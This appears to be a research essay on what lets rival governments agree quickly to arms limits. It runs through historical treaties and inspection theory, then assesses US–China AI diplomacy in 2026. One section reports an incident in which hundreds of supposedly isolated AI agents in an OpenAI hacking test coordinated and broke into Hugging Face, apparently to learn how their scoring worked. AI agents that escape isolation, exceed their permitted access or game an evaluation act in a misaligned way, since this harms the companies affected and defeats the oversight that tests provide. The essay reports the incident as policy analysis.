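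Because the two leaders made promises instead of a treaty, neither needed a legislature's approval. They also did not agree on inspections or an exchange of data. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, describe this as trading durability for speed. They also note that Gorbachev's reply included an overlooked offer to negotiate a binding and verifiable treaty on tactical weapons. Washington was not ready for such talks, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December.

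Both governments destroyed or withdrew large numbers of weapons, but nobody outside Russia has been able to confirm how completely it kept its promises. American officials have long estimated that Russia still has between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads. Bush's pledge also left room for a reversal because it covered ships only in "normal circumstances", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. The United States is now developing a new nuclear cruise missile for its submarines, and in 2023 Vladimir Putin said that Russia had moved tactical weapons to Belarus.

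All five possible explanations for speed apply here. The coup was a crisis, Gorbachev had proposed similar cuts years earlier, the weapons were easy to give up, the Soviet government was weak, and the cuts did not need ratification. Avoiding a treaty looks the most important, because the Soviet Union no longer existed three months later and START I, which it had already signed, did not enter into force until 1994. However, an informal approach had not been enough in 1985.

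### Inspectors in Antarctica and Syria

Two of the six agreements provided for on-site inspection, and in both the great powers had nothing of their own to hide. Disagreement over such inspection defeated the Baruch Plan and limited the test ban to three environments.

The Antarctic Treaty grew out of the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, when twelve countries ran research programmes on and around the continent. In May 1958 the United States invited the other eleven to negotiate. Preparatory talks lasted until October 1959 (Beck 1985, *Preparatory meetings for the Antarctic Treaty, 1958–59*), and the twelve countries signed on 1 December. The treaty banned military activity and nuclear explosions and opened every station to inspection at any time. Seven of the countries claimed territory, and some of the claims overlapped. The treaty left the claims as they were, so no country had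 to give one up or recognise another's. Neither superpower had made a claim, according to Te Ara's *Antarctica and New Zealand*, and neither kept weapons there. Soviet leaders, who would not admit inspectors at home, could accept them at Antarctic research stations.

Syria accepted inspectors because it feared American bombing. On 21 August 2013 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States prepared to bomb the forces of President Bashar al-Assad. On 9 September Russia, his main ally, proposed that Syria surrender its chemical weapons to avert the attack. The American and Russian foreign ministers agreed on a framework on 14 September after nearly three days of talks in Geneva, according to DW's *Deal struck on Syrian weapons* (2013). Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day.

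The Chemical Weapons Convention already existed, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had been inspecting stockpiles since 1997. On 27 September 2013, its executive council approved a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons by mid-2014, with inspections from 1 October, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *OPCW Executive Council adopts historic decision on destruction of Syria chemical weapons* (2013). Horner's *Plan Set to Rid Syria of Chemical Arms* reports that the Security Council unanimously endorsed the plan a few hours later. Syria had agreed to apply the convention provisionally, so inspectors could start work two weeks before it legally bound the country.

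Groundwork, crisis and Syrian weakness contributed to this speed, and the two powers that wrote the terms gave up nothing. Syria handed over the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared, and foreign ships and plants destroyed most of them. But it had not declared everything. A Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. The deal removed most of Syria's arsenal in under a year, which no slower method had done, but it could not ensure that Syria complied once the threat of bombing had receded.

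### The treaty that fits worst

In five of the six cases, the governments that could have blocked the agreement gave up little that they valued. Syria gave up more, but was in no position to refuse. Those five agreements also built on earlier work, such as a framework convention, a set of guidelines or an existing inspectorate. Not all six followed a crisis, since the Antarctic Treaty did not. Most of these quick negotiations, like the ten days of talks in Moscow in 1963, came at the end of a slower process. However, all six cases were chosen because they were quick, so they can't show that well-prepared agreements that require governments to give up little are usually reached quickly. The 1948 proposal for Antarctica also required governments to give up little, but it made no progress for a decade.

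The Washington Naval Treaty is the exception, because it was reached quickly without a war scare or a commission spending years on the text. After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning new battleships. On 12 November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries stop building capital ships, the largest warships, for ten years, scrap ships already under construction, and fix the remaining American, British and Japanese fleets in the ratio 10:10:6. Five countries, including France and Italy, signed a treaty on these lines on 6 February 1922, limiting the most important weapons of the world's leading navies.

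The Washington Naval Conference was less of an exception than it looks. Senator William Borah and others in Congress opposed the expensive American building programme, so the secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, was giving up ships he might never have got. Japan's chief delegate, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, thought cuts could favour Japan because the American fleet would shrink too, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Japan also obtained limits on American and British bases in the western Pacific. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that Hughes could concede these because Congress would never have paid to fortify Guam and the Philippines in peacetime. 1914-1918-online judges that Britain did worst from Hughes's tonnage ratio. The governments managed without inspectors because battleships take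 years to build in shipyards that foreigners can observe.

Even so, the signatories destroyed modern ships, and Japan accepted an inferior ratio that many of its officers resented. Of the six agreements, this one comes closest to what scenario writers imagine, a quick agreement between rivals to give up part of their main competition. The conference could not agree on numbers of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, and the navies soon began competing in large cruisers built just under the treaty's size limit. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the limits ended two years later.

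## What theory says about when rivals agree to limits

In 1961 the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin defined arms control as any military cooperation between "potential enemies" that aims to make war less likely, less violent if it comes, and cheaper to prepare for (quoted in Vaynman 2026, *Enemies in Agreement*). By this definition the 1963 hotline was arms control, although it limited no weapons. The definition also does not require trust. The five naval powers of 1922 could want to spend less on shipbuilding without liking each other.

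Arms control agreements are rarer than we would expect if enemies share these interests. Vaynman, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, has found only about 225 since 1713, fewer than one a year. Her count includes terms that winners imposed on beaten enemies, such as the Treaty of Versailles, so rivals who were free to refuse have agreed even less often.

### Inspectors see too much

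*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) compares arming to war, because both waste resources that the two sides could have kept by negotiating the same result. In 2016 the world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces, about 2.2 per cent of its output. The usual explanation for why arms control is rare is that each government fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a government can prove that it isn't cheating by allowing inspections, and the usual explanation doesn't account for why governments so often refuse.

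Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors learn more than they came to check. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base. Inspection must therefore be likely enough to catch cheating to deter it, without revealing so much that the inspecting side would rather use the information than keep the deal. If any inspection thorough enough to deter cheating would reveal too much, no deal is possible. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

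They derive it from a game between two states. In each round the first state offers the second a share of whatever they are disputing, or else takes a costly step such as war or building more weapons. The second state can secretly try to arm. In a simplified notation, it will keep a deal without inspectors only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here k is the second state's cost of trying to arm, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that round. The first state always notices a success and detects a failed attempt with probability τ. S is what the two states save by having a deal, all of which the first can offer the second as a reward. G is how much better off the second would be with its new weapons than if the first caught and punished it. The factor δ, less than 1, discounts anything that comes a round later. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and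 the right side is the expected profit from cheating.

If spies and satellites make τ high enough, the states can agree without inspectors. If not, the second state can raise τ by letting inspectors in, but this also makes the first state stronger in any later conflict. Beyond some level of openness, the first state would do better to attack or race than to keep the agreement.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if openness did not also expose secrets, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting cheating was. Under perfect inspection, the other side would see any cheating at once and respond as it would have without a deal, so signing would leave it no worse off. This result depends on the model's assumptions that inspection has no downside other than exposing secrets and that bargaining takes no time.

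### A worked example

In an invented example, two rivals each gain 10 from keeping a deal, 30 from cheating undetected and 0 from having no deal, and each loses 20 if caught cheating. If inspectors detect cheating with probability p, a rival that cheats can expect 30(1 − p) − 20p. This is no more than the 10 from keeping the deal when p is at least 0.4.

Inspection at that level also exposes a state's secrets. This happens whether or not the state cheats, so it does not change the 0.4, but it does affect whether the deal is worth signing.

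| Situation | Detection needed | Cost of exposed secrets | Value of the deal to each side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors see little else | 0.4 | 4 | 6 | Both sign |
| Inspectors see a great deal | 0.4 | 12 | −2 | Neither signs |
| Satellites can do the job alone | 0.4 | 0 | 10 | Both sign, without inspectors |
| Undetected cheating is worth 80 | 0.7 | 7 | 3 | Both sign, but with less to gain |

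The last row assumes that exposure rises in step with detection, from 4 at a probability of 0.4 to 7 at 0.7.

The example simplifies the argument by treating exposure as a fixed loss. In the article, the loss comes from what the rival might do with the information, and a deal can fail because the inspecting state cannot convincingly promise not to use what its inspectors have learned.

The amount of inspection a limit requires helps explain why governments prefer some limits to others. Coe and Vaynman point out that a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less checking than a complete ban, since a few hidden bombs matter less when the rival has a hundred. The Baruch Plan aimed for zero, so it needed the most demanding inspections, and the order of steps was also in dispute. Coe and Vaynman also argue that a ban on producing fissile material is easier to check than a ban on turning it into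 bombs. Reactors and enrichment plants are large and few, while a government could assemble a bomb at any of its military bases, which hold other secrets.

### Iraq, the interwar navies and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three arms races that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share does not show how much of the spending the trade-off caused, but they infer that the trade-off was common enough to explain a substantial part of the failures to agree on limits.

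Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing international inspections. Coe and Vaynman, following the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein did this to protect himself. The CIA was supporting plots against him and had penetrated the inspection teams. Inspectors wanted to enter his palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work but were also his homes. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. American officials mostly took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Still, Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so a deal would have needed intrusive inspections for as long as it lasted.

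Between the world wars, governments limited battleships but failed to limit armies and aircraft. Spies and newspapers could keep track of battleships, but conscripts and commercial aircraft could quickly become military forces, so France insisted on inspections. Britain refused them partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and inspectors would have shown the French how little Britain could do to keep its promise to help defend them against Germany. Governments were often most secretive about their own weakness. Khrushchev resisted inspectors for a reason similar to Britain's, and in 1946 Washington hid how few bombs it had.

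The Cold War evidence is uneven. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making the 1972 limits possible after the 1964 freeze proposal failed. But parity between the United States and the Soviet Union fits the timing better than the ability to count missiles by satellite does, and Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that a 1964 freeze would have left the Soviet Union behind. They also misdate the 1972 agreement to 1979, which nearly doubles the time satellites appear to have had to make a difference.

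The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles supports them better, because the same two governments rejected intrusive inspections before accepting them. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, and Moscow refused. As a deal came closer, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would be able to visit factories working on stealth aircraft and radar. They nicknamed it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because in theory it would have opened a breakfast cereal plant to inspection. The CIA advised giving up on-site inspections altogether.

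One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25. Their first stages were identical but their second stages differed in size, so engineers developed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage inside its container without revealing the rest of the design. The Pentagon had asked a government laboratory for ideas in late 1983, after the first round of talks collapsed, so the scanner was well advanced by the time politicians needed it.

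Soviet leaders also changed their minds about the risk of inspections. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that inspectors of Soviet forces in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning weak and disorganised divisions. The politicians overruled him because they had concluded that openness would embarrass the generals more than it would endanger the country.

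How risky inspection seems therefore depends on what leaders believe, and it can seem less risky to new leaders even if the technology hasn't changed. This also makes the theory harder to test. A researcher who already knows the outcome can usually find officials who thought the risk was bearable if the governments signed, or someone who warned about spies if talks failed. Documents written before the outcome, such as a 1951 CIA estimate that weighed what each side would learn from inspections, are better evidence than memoirs.

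Against the view that domestic politics prevents arms control, Coe and Vaynman argue that American hawks and doves disagreed mainly about how much inspection was enough. Without the trade-off between transparency and security, they argue, Washington and Moscow could have adopted whatever level satisfied the hawks. The Iran deal does not fit this argument neatly. The United States left while the IAEA was reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Critics did complain about access to military bases, but they also disliked what the deal gave Iran in return.

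### Haggling over a deal that lasts

Coe and Vaynman's model can show whether a deal is possible, but not how long governments will take to reach it. In the model, one side makes an offer, the other accepts or refuses, and how they divide the gains does not affect the result. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, concentrates on the bargaining over terms that this model leaves out. Scholars had argued over whether fear of cheating or fear of a rival gaining more was the larger obstacle to cooperation. Fearon identified a third obstacle, the need for states to agree on terms before they can enforce them.

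When governments expect a deal to last a long time, it is easier to enforce, because a government that cheated would lose many years of benefits. But it is also harder to negotiate, because each clause is worth more, which gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms. Suppose a better clause is worth 1 point a year and a year of stalemate means losing 5. Delaying a three-year deal by a year to win the clause gains 3 points and loses 5, while the same delay to a thirty-year deal gains 30 for the same loss.

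This may partly explain why Kennedy and Khrushchev could not close the gap between three inspections and seven in a treaty meant to be permanent. In 1972, the superpowers froze their missile launchers for only five years and left lasting limits for later. *AI 2040* follows the same order, with a quick pause before the long argument over rules. But the ABM Treaty, signed the same day as the missile freeze, had no end date. Either side could withdraw on notice, which may have made permanence less alarming.

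A state whose power is growing is also difficult to bind, because it cannot credibly promise not to demand more if it later becomes strong enough. Its rival can foresee this and may prefer to race, or even to attack, while still ahead. In the 1990s the political scientist Robert Powell used such shifts in power to explain why states arm or go to war. Coe and Vaynman reply that if inspection were safe and thorough, a deal would solve the problem by stopping the arming that causes the shift.

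That works when the new power comes from weapons, but not when it comes from an economy or a technology that the treaty leaves alone. It also works badly for a state that is behind and expects to catch up, as the Soviet Union did in 1964. An agreement has to offer such a state something better than its prospects without one, or come after it has caught up.

Governments may also want arms control to gain an advantage. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes this aim from disarmament and stability, and argues that policymakers usually pursue several of these aims at once, as the Nixon administration did with the ABM Treaty. Coe and Vaynman think the desire for superiority cannot explain why deals fail, since even a government that wants to stay ahead would rather spend less to do so. But the other government also has to sign, and mixed aims can help because officials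 who disagree about a treaty's purpose can still support the same text.

### A cartel of two

The superpowers could agree more easily about other countries' weapons than about their own. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the superpowers colluded to stop the spread of the bomb. Two simpler accounts treat the Non-Proliferation Treaty as either a cartel, in which the strong coerce the weak, or a grand bargain, in which most countries give up the bomb voluntarily in exchange for benefits. Coe and Vaynman think neither approach would have been enough alone, because some countries would comply only under pressure, and the superpowers could manage that pressure only if most others complied willingly.

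One study explains the nuclear nonproliferation regime as collusion between the superpowers, which it traces to their early experience of new nuclear powers disrupting relations within their alliances. Using data on how Washington and Moscow reacted when countries failed to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty or broke it, the study concludes that the regime has reduced proliferation substantially, contrary to earlier research. The negotiations of 1966 fit this account well, since the two governments settled the central wording before Washington consulted West Germany. Israel, India and Pakistan fit less well, because they stayed out of the treaty and built bombs. The collusion also took time to develop. In 1963 Khrushchev showed no interest in acting with Kennedy against the Chinese bomb programme.

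Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, extends the idea to Cold War arms control as a whole, which he sees partly as a joint effort to contain challenges to American and Soviet dominance. A statistical study by Tobias Risse, summarised in Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control*, finds that smaller countries that are rivals of a major power support arms control less, because major powers can shape the terms to restrict their rivals more than themselves. Rivalry between two major powers makes no substantial difference to their support, since it increases both the disadvantages and the benefits of arms control. If this is right, hostility between Washington and Beijing would not by itself rule out an agreement or encourage one.

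The arrangement also avoided the worst of the inspection problem, because it let no inspectors into the superpowers' own weapons plants.

### What a crisis could change

All of these theories can explain an agreement without a war scare, but a scare could still matter. In the worked example, suppose a near-war convinces both governments that having no deal is worth −5 instead of 0. The deal with a loss of 12 from exposed secrets is still worth −2, but both now prefer it. If the fear fades and having no deal seems worth 0 again, both will want to leave. Similarly, Syria's compliance after 2013 did not outlast the threat of American bombing.

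A crisis can also make agreement harder, because a government that has just feared an attack has more reason to hide its missiles. The Cuban missile crisis probably made Kennedy and Khrushchev value a deal more, but it did not make them accept much more scrutiny of their weapons, since the test ban treaty they agreed to in 1963 needed no inspectors.

Vaynman explains the timing differently in her book. She argues that agreements become more likely when political upheaval in one country makes its rival less sure what to expect. The upheaval can be a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest, and it need not bring anyone friendlier to power.

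Suppose a government gains 10 from a deal if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the government loses 20 without inspectors but only 8 with them, because they discover the cheating earlier. A government that is 90 per cent sure its rival will cheat expects to lose about 6 even with inspectors. If a change of leadership in the rival state lowers that to 50 per cent, the government expects to gain 1 from the inspected deal but lose 5 from the uninspected one. The added uncertainty makes an agreement worth the risk, but only with strong monitoring. Vaynman expects weaker monitoring between states that already cooperate. They have been relying on informal understandings, and new doubts lead them to write these down, with light reporting and few inspectors.

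Vaynman's main example is again the 1987 missile treaty. Washington was unsure about Gorbachev, and in late 1986 Gorbachev's advisers were studying Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in Congress. The Soviet half of the argument is partly inference because, as Vaynman acknowledges, precise accounts are scarce. The 1963 test ban fits less well, because the same two leaders who had failed to agree in 1961 signed a treaty without inspectors. She claims only that upheaval makes agreements more likely on average, so some can still form in stable times. The promises that followed the 1991 coup in Moscow fall outside her main subject, which is written agreements.

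*AI 2040* combines a newly elected president with a deal that includes intrusive auditing, as she would expect between adversaries. An election might make Beijing more willing to take a risk on Washington, but it would not settle how to verify limits on AI.

### Doubts about the gains

The models can show that a familiar explanation is incomplete, as Coe and Vaynman do with the fear of cheating. But nobody can observe the quantities in the equations, so the models can't be used to measure how much Stalin stood to lose from inspection in 1946. Statistics on many agreements can show whether treaties tend to follow upheavals, but not whether an upheaval caused a particular treaty. Coe and Vaynman studied three arms races that vary widely in period and weapons, but they chose the cases, and three are too few to establish how often the trade-off is decisive elsewhere.

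Some scholars think the emphasis on inspection skips an earlier question. Weisiger (2024) says in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that the question of why adversaries negotiate at all comes before the question of how to enforce an agreement. Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that adversaries have a reason to negotiate, because a deal always saves the two sides something.

Others doubt that the savings are real. The foreword to *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge 2026) praises the book for showing that the United States has spent a century expecting mutual benefit and honest compliance, and has repeatedly fared worse than the other side. It places Dodge in the tradition of the strategist Colin Gray, whose *House of Cards* (1992) argued that rivals hostile enough to need arms control cannot get it, while those who can get it do not need it. Several agreements fit Gray's argument,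 including the superpowers' promise not to share nuclear weapons, which neither much wanted to share. The 1987 treaty is a harder case, because it required both sides to destroy missiles they had recently deployed at great expense. Gray's defenders could reply that the hostility was already easing by then, but unless they can measure hostility separately from the willingness to sign, they could explain away almost any treaty in the same way.

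## Which of the conditions hold for AI in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and discussed AI each time. By early December they had promised to keep talking and to warn each other of serious incidents, but had not agreed to limit any AI system. Colin Gray would have expected little more from two such rivals, but the two governments have come much closer to meeting some of the six conditions than others.

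### The breach of July

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (programs that pursue a task with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and thought it had isolated them from one another. METR, an American group that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

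This breach is the nearest thing to a *triggering crisis* that AI has produced, but it was a weak one. The attacker and the victim were both companies based in the United States. Fallout from the Bravo test and radiation from Chernobyl reached people abroad, whose governments could demand something in return. China had no such complaint in July, and the breach mostly left the US government with a problem about its own companies.

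Much of what Washington did next was also domestic. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI, as Axios reported in September. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. One aim is to stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", as happened in July.

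The United States and China announced their incident channel on 25 September, about ten weeks after the breach. The 1963 hotline took nearly eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, so if the breach led to the channel, it did so quickly. But the two leaders had already agreed in May to start talks on AI. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) lists the channel among tariff cuts and coal purchases and does not present it as an answer to the breach. The White House wording it quotes commits the two countries only to "establish" a channel, whereas the Chernobyl convention set out what a government must report and to whom.

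### What the two governments fear

Some people building AI now say publicly that its pace worries them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on how fast to go, and cooperation between governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to set a pace, according to the news agency ANI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are.

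Trump had asked American companies not to slow down, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Before the September summit he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same. Afterwards he told reporters that China wanted to halt American progress because the United States was so far ahead, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. His two claims about what China wanted are hard to reconcile. In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" and called the technology "almost completely good".

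On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for him and notes that he gave no details. The announcement may not contradict the Shenzhen speech, because two governments can make rules for themselves without a global body. But negotiators have little basis for an agreement when a president changes his account of the danger from week to week.

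Xi has been steadier. He called in September and again in November for AI to stay under human control, though the phrase commits Beijing to nothing specific. Chinese researchers provide better evidence of concern. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) points out that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found its results similar to his company's. Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, concludes that concern about the worst risks is no longer one-sided.

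US and Chinese officials can most easily admit to a shared fear of third parties. In May Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two countries would work to keep the most powerful models from "non-state actors", meaning criminals and terrorists. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) observes that this moves the subject from military rivalry to a threat both governments can accept. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in the 1960s, when they agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries before agreeing to limit their own.

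The precedent is less encouraging on how much each side would have to give up. In 1968 each superpower gave up something it could easily spare. Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download, and Fudan University credits this with winning over developers around the world. American companies mostly keep their best models on their own servers. A rule that kept advanced models away from criminals would therefore require China to give up more than the United States, unless Washington offered something to balance it.

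The *shared danger* condition partly holds. Both governments acknowledge risks from criminals and accidents, but neither leader has publicly described uncontrolled AI as dangerous enough to justify stopping.

### A lead that Washington will not freeze

American officials present their country's lead in AI as the reason they can hold talks with China. Bessent said in May that the Chinese were "substantially behind us" and that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance". The size of the lead depends on the measure. According to figures from Stanford University's AI Index, cited by Fudan University, the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 on Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Private investment in AI was about 23 times greater in the United States, while China led in patents, robotics and energy infrastructure.

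A mixture of advantages like this need not prevent agreement. When the United States and the Soviet Union reached one in 1972, the Soviet lead in launchers roughly offset the American lead in bombers and warheads. But those negotiators could count launchers and bombers, while nobody has a convincing way to weigh better models against more robots. Bessent's remarks also suggest that Washington doesn't want a balance.

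Chips are the one American advantage that Washington can trade. The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, but around the time of the May summit it approved purchases of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, by about ten Chinese companies. Each could buy up to 75,000, for a total of about 750,000. Nvidia had delivered none when Fudan University published its account later that month. In November, Bessent complained of "a paucity of orders", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

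Beijing had reasons not to rush. The American rules give Washington a share of the revenue and route the chips through the United States for testing, where Chinese officials worry that someone could tamper with them. China's own industry is also growing, and it supplied more than 41 per cent of the AI chips shipped in the country in 2025. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

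Some people have proposed a "chips for safety" bargain, in which Washington would ease its controls and Beijing would promise stronger safety measures. Singer thinks Washington should refuse this in 2026, as it did in 2024. The order of steps, which divided Baruch and Gromyko, is a problem here too. China would keep the chips even if it later dropped its promises, many of which nobody can yet check. Selling the chips in small batches would reduce the risk, because Washington could stop after a violation.

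The offer also loses value over time. Trump told reporters on 20 November that if the United States didn't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". If he is right, Washington has a reason to trade soon and Beijing has a reason to wait. Either way, the two governments lack an *acceptable relative position* from which to make a broad deal, because each expects to improve its position and the stronger one openly says it means to stay ahead.

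### What inspectors could and could not see

Finding large data centres is still much easier than learning what their chips are doing. A company can rent computing power in another country, so an inspector who counted every chip in a building might not know whose work the chips were running. The November American rules are meant to close this gap for China by restricting remote access.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, RAND, 2025) describes six largely independent ways governments could check compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Because a cheat would have to defeat several of these at once, the researchers think governments could eventually verify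 such rules with some confidence. But they warn that nobody has built or stress-tested many of the technologies.

The dispute over the H200 suggests that mistrust, as well as engineering, makes verification difficult. Beijing suspects American testers of adding back doors to chips that it has chosen to buy. Verification built into chips would require Beijing to trust foreign designs in its most important data centres, and Washington to trust Chinese equipment. Joint design, in which engineers from both countries examine every part, could help, but it would take time that the fictional treaties rarely allow.

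The trade-off between inspection and secrecy may be worse for AI than for missiles, because a trained model is a set of numbers that an inspector could copy. Rivals can also learn from a model without an inspection by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. In 2026 the White House accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of doing this on an industrial scale. Distillation can take less computing than training the original model did, so a limit on large training runs would miss some of the progress it was meant to stop.

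Testing finished models is easier to arrange. Singer suggests that the two governments start by comparing methods, such as how to organise "red teams" that try to make a model misbehave, without sharing sensitive knowledge, for instance in biology. He compares this to crash tests for cars, but admits that AI tests have few common standards and that a model can change after its release. American and Soviet scientists did comparable work on nuclear tests in Geneva in 1958.

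*Tolerable verification* exists for some small agreements. Two governments can exchange test results or declare large data centres without exposing much. They cannot yet verify a broad limit on training well enough to satisfy a suspicious government.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Official talks on AI have produced more meetings than text.

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed about AI | Form it took |
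|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Little beyond an exchange of views | First official dialogue |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Affirmed by both presidents |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To start a government dialogue | Chinese official statement |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel | White House fact sheet |
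| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should always take part in military decisions | Bessent's account on television |

The Geneva meeting failed largely because the delegations had different aims. Singer recalls that the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted an end to export controls. The second Trump administration never scheduled another round, and the dialogue lapsed for two years.

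Official statements do not support one news aggregator's report that the United States and China signed an AI safety protocol in May 2026. The White House's list of the summit's results does not mention AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026) mentions only an agreement "to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI". The confusion probably began with Bessent, whom the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Wraps China Visit* quotes as planning to "set up a protocol".

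The name of the September dialogue can mislead because Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. He thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. The two governments are therefore not necessarily discussing the far more capable systems that *AI 2040* is meant to control. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) adds that they would speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis.

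The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is broader than the one reached in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is less well supported. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included it. TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. Satellite monitoring could not show whether an officer or a program chose a target.

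The Treasury's leading role is another weakness. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations a few days before the September summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Including AI in trade talks gives it a regular place on the leaders' agenda, but it competes there with tariffs and farm exports. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thinks the two governments may prefer to start with easier subjects such as agriculture, partly to build trust.

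Still, the groundwork is better than it was a year ago. The AI talks have moved more slowly than those in the scenarios, but they are not slow compared with past nuclear negotiations. If the understanding that Biden and Xi reached in San Francisco in November 2023 counts as the first official proposal, the talks had lasted three years by the Shenzhen meeting. The test ban took at least eight years, and by the third year governments had not yet held the Geneva conference of scientists.

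### Voters, companies and Congress

American voters are a possible but ambiguous source of *domestic support*. According to KJZZ, voters from both parties in the November midterm elections opposed the unlimited growth of data centres. Their complaints included pollution and noise. People who object to a data centre in their town don't necessarily support inspections by Chinese auditors, and they might be content to see it built elsewhere.

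Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Other members of Congress oppose any concession to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has advanced the MATCH Act, which would bring allies' restrictions on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones. A treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate, so it would need support from many of the senators who most distrust Beijing.

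Trump's cabinet is also divided. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, favours selling chips to China, while Bessent is more hawkish. Trump has sided with each at times. He also said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. That policy would prevent the exchange of data centres described in *AI 2040*.

Chinese opinion is much harder to judge, because the government controls most public debate. Fudan University expects Beijing to refuse "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair access to chips. The same officials are unlikely to accept American auditors in Chinese data centres quickly, although Soviet leaders changed their minds about inspectors between the early 1980s and 1987.

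### A real draft beside the imagined ones

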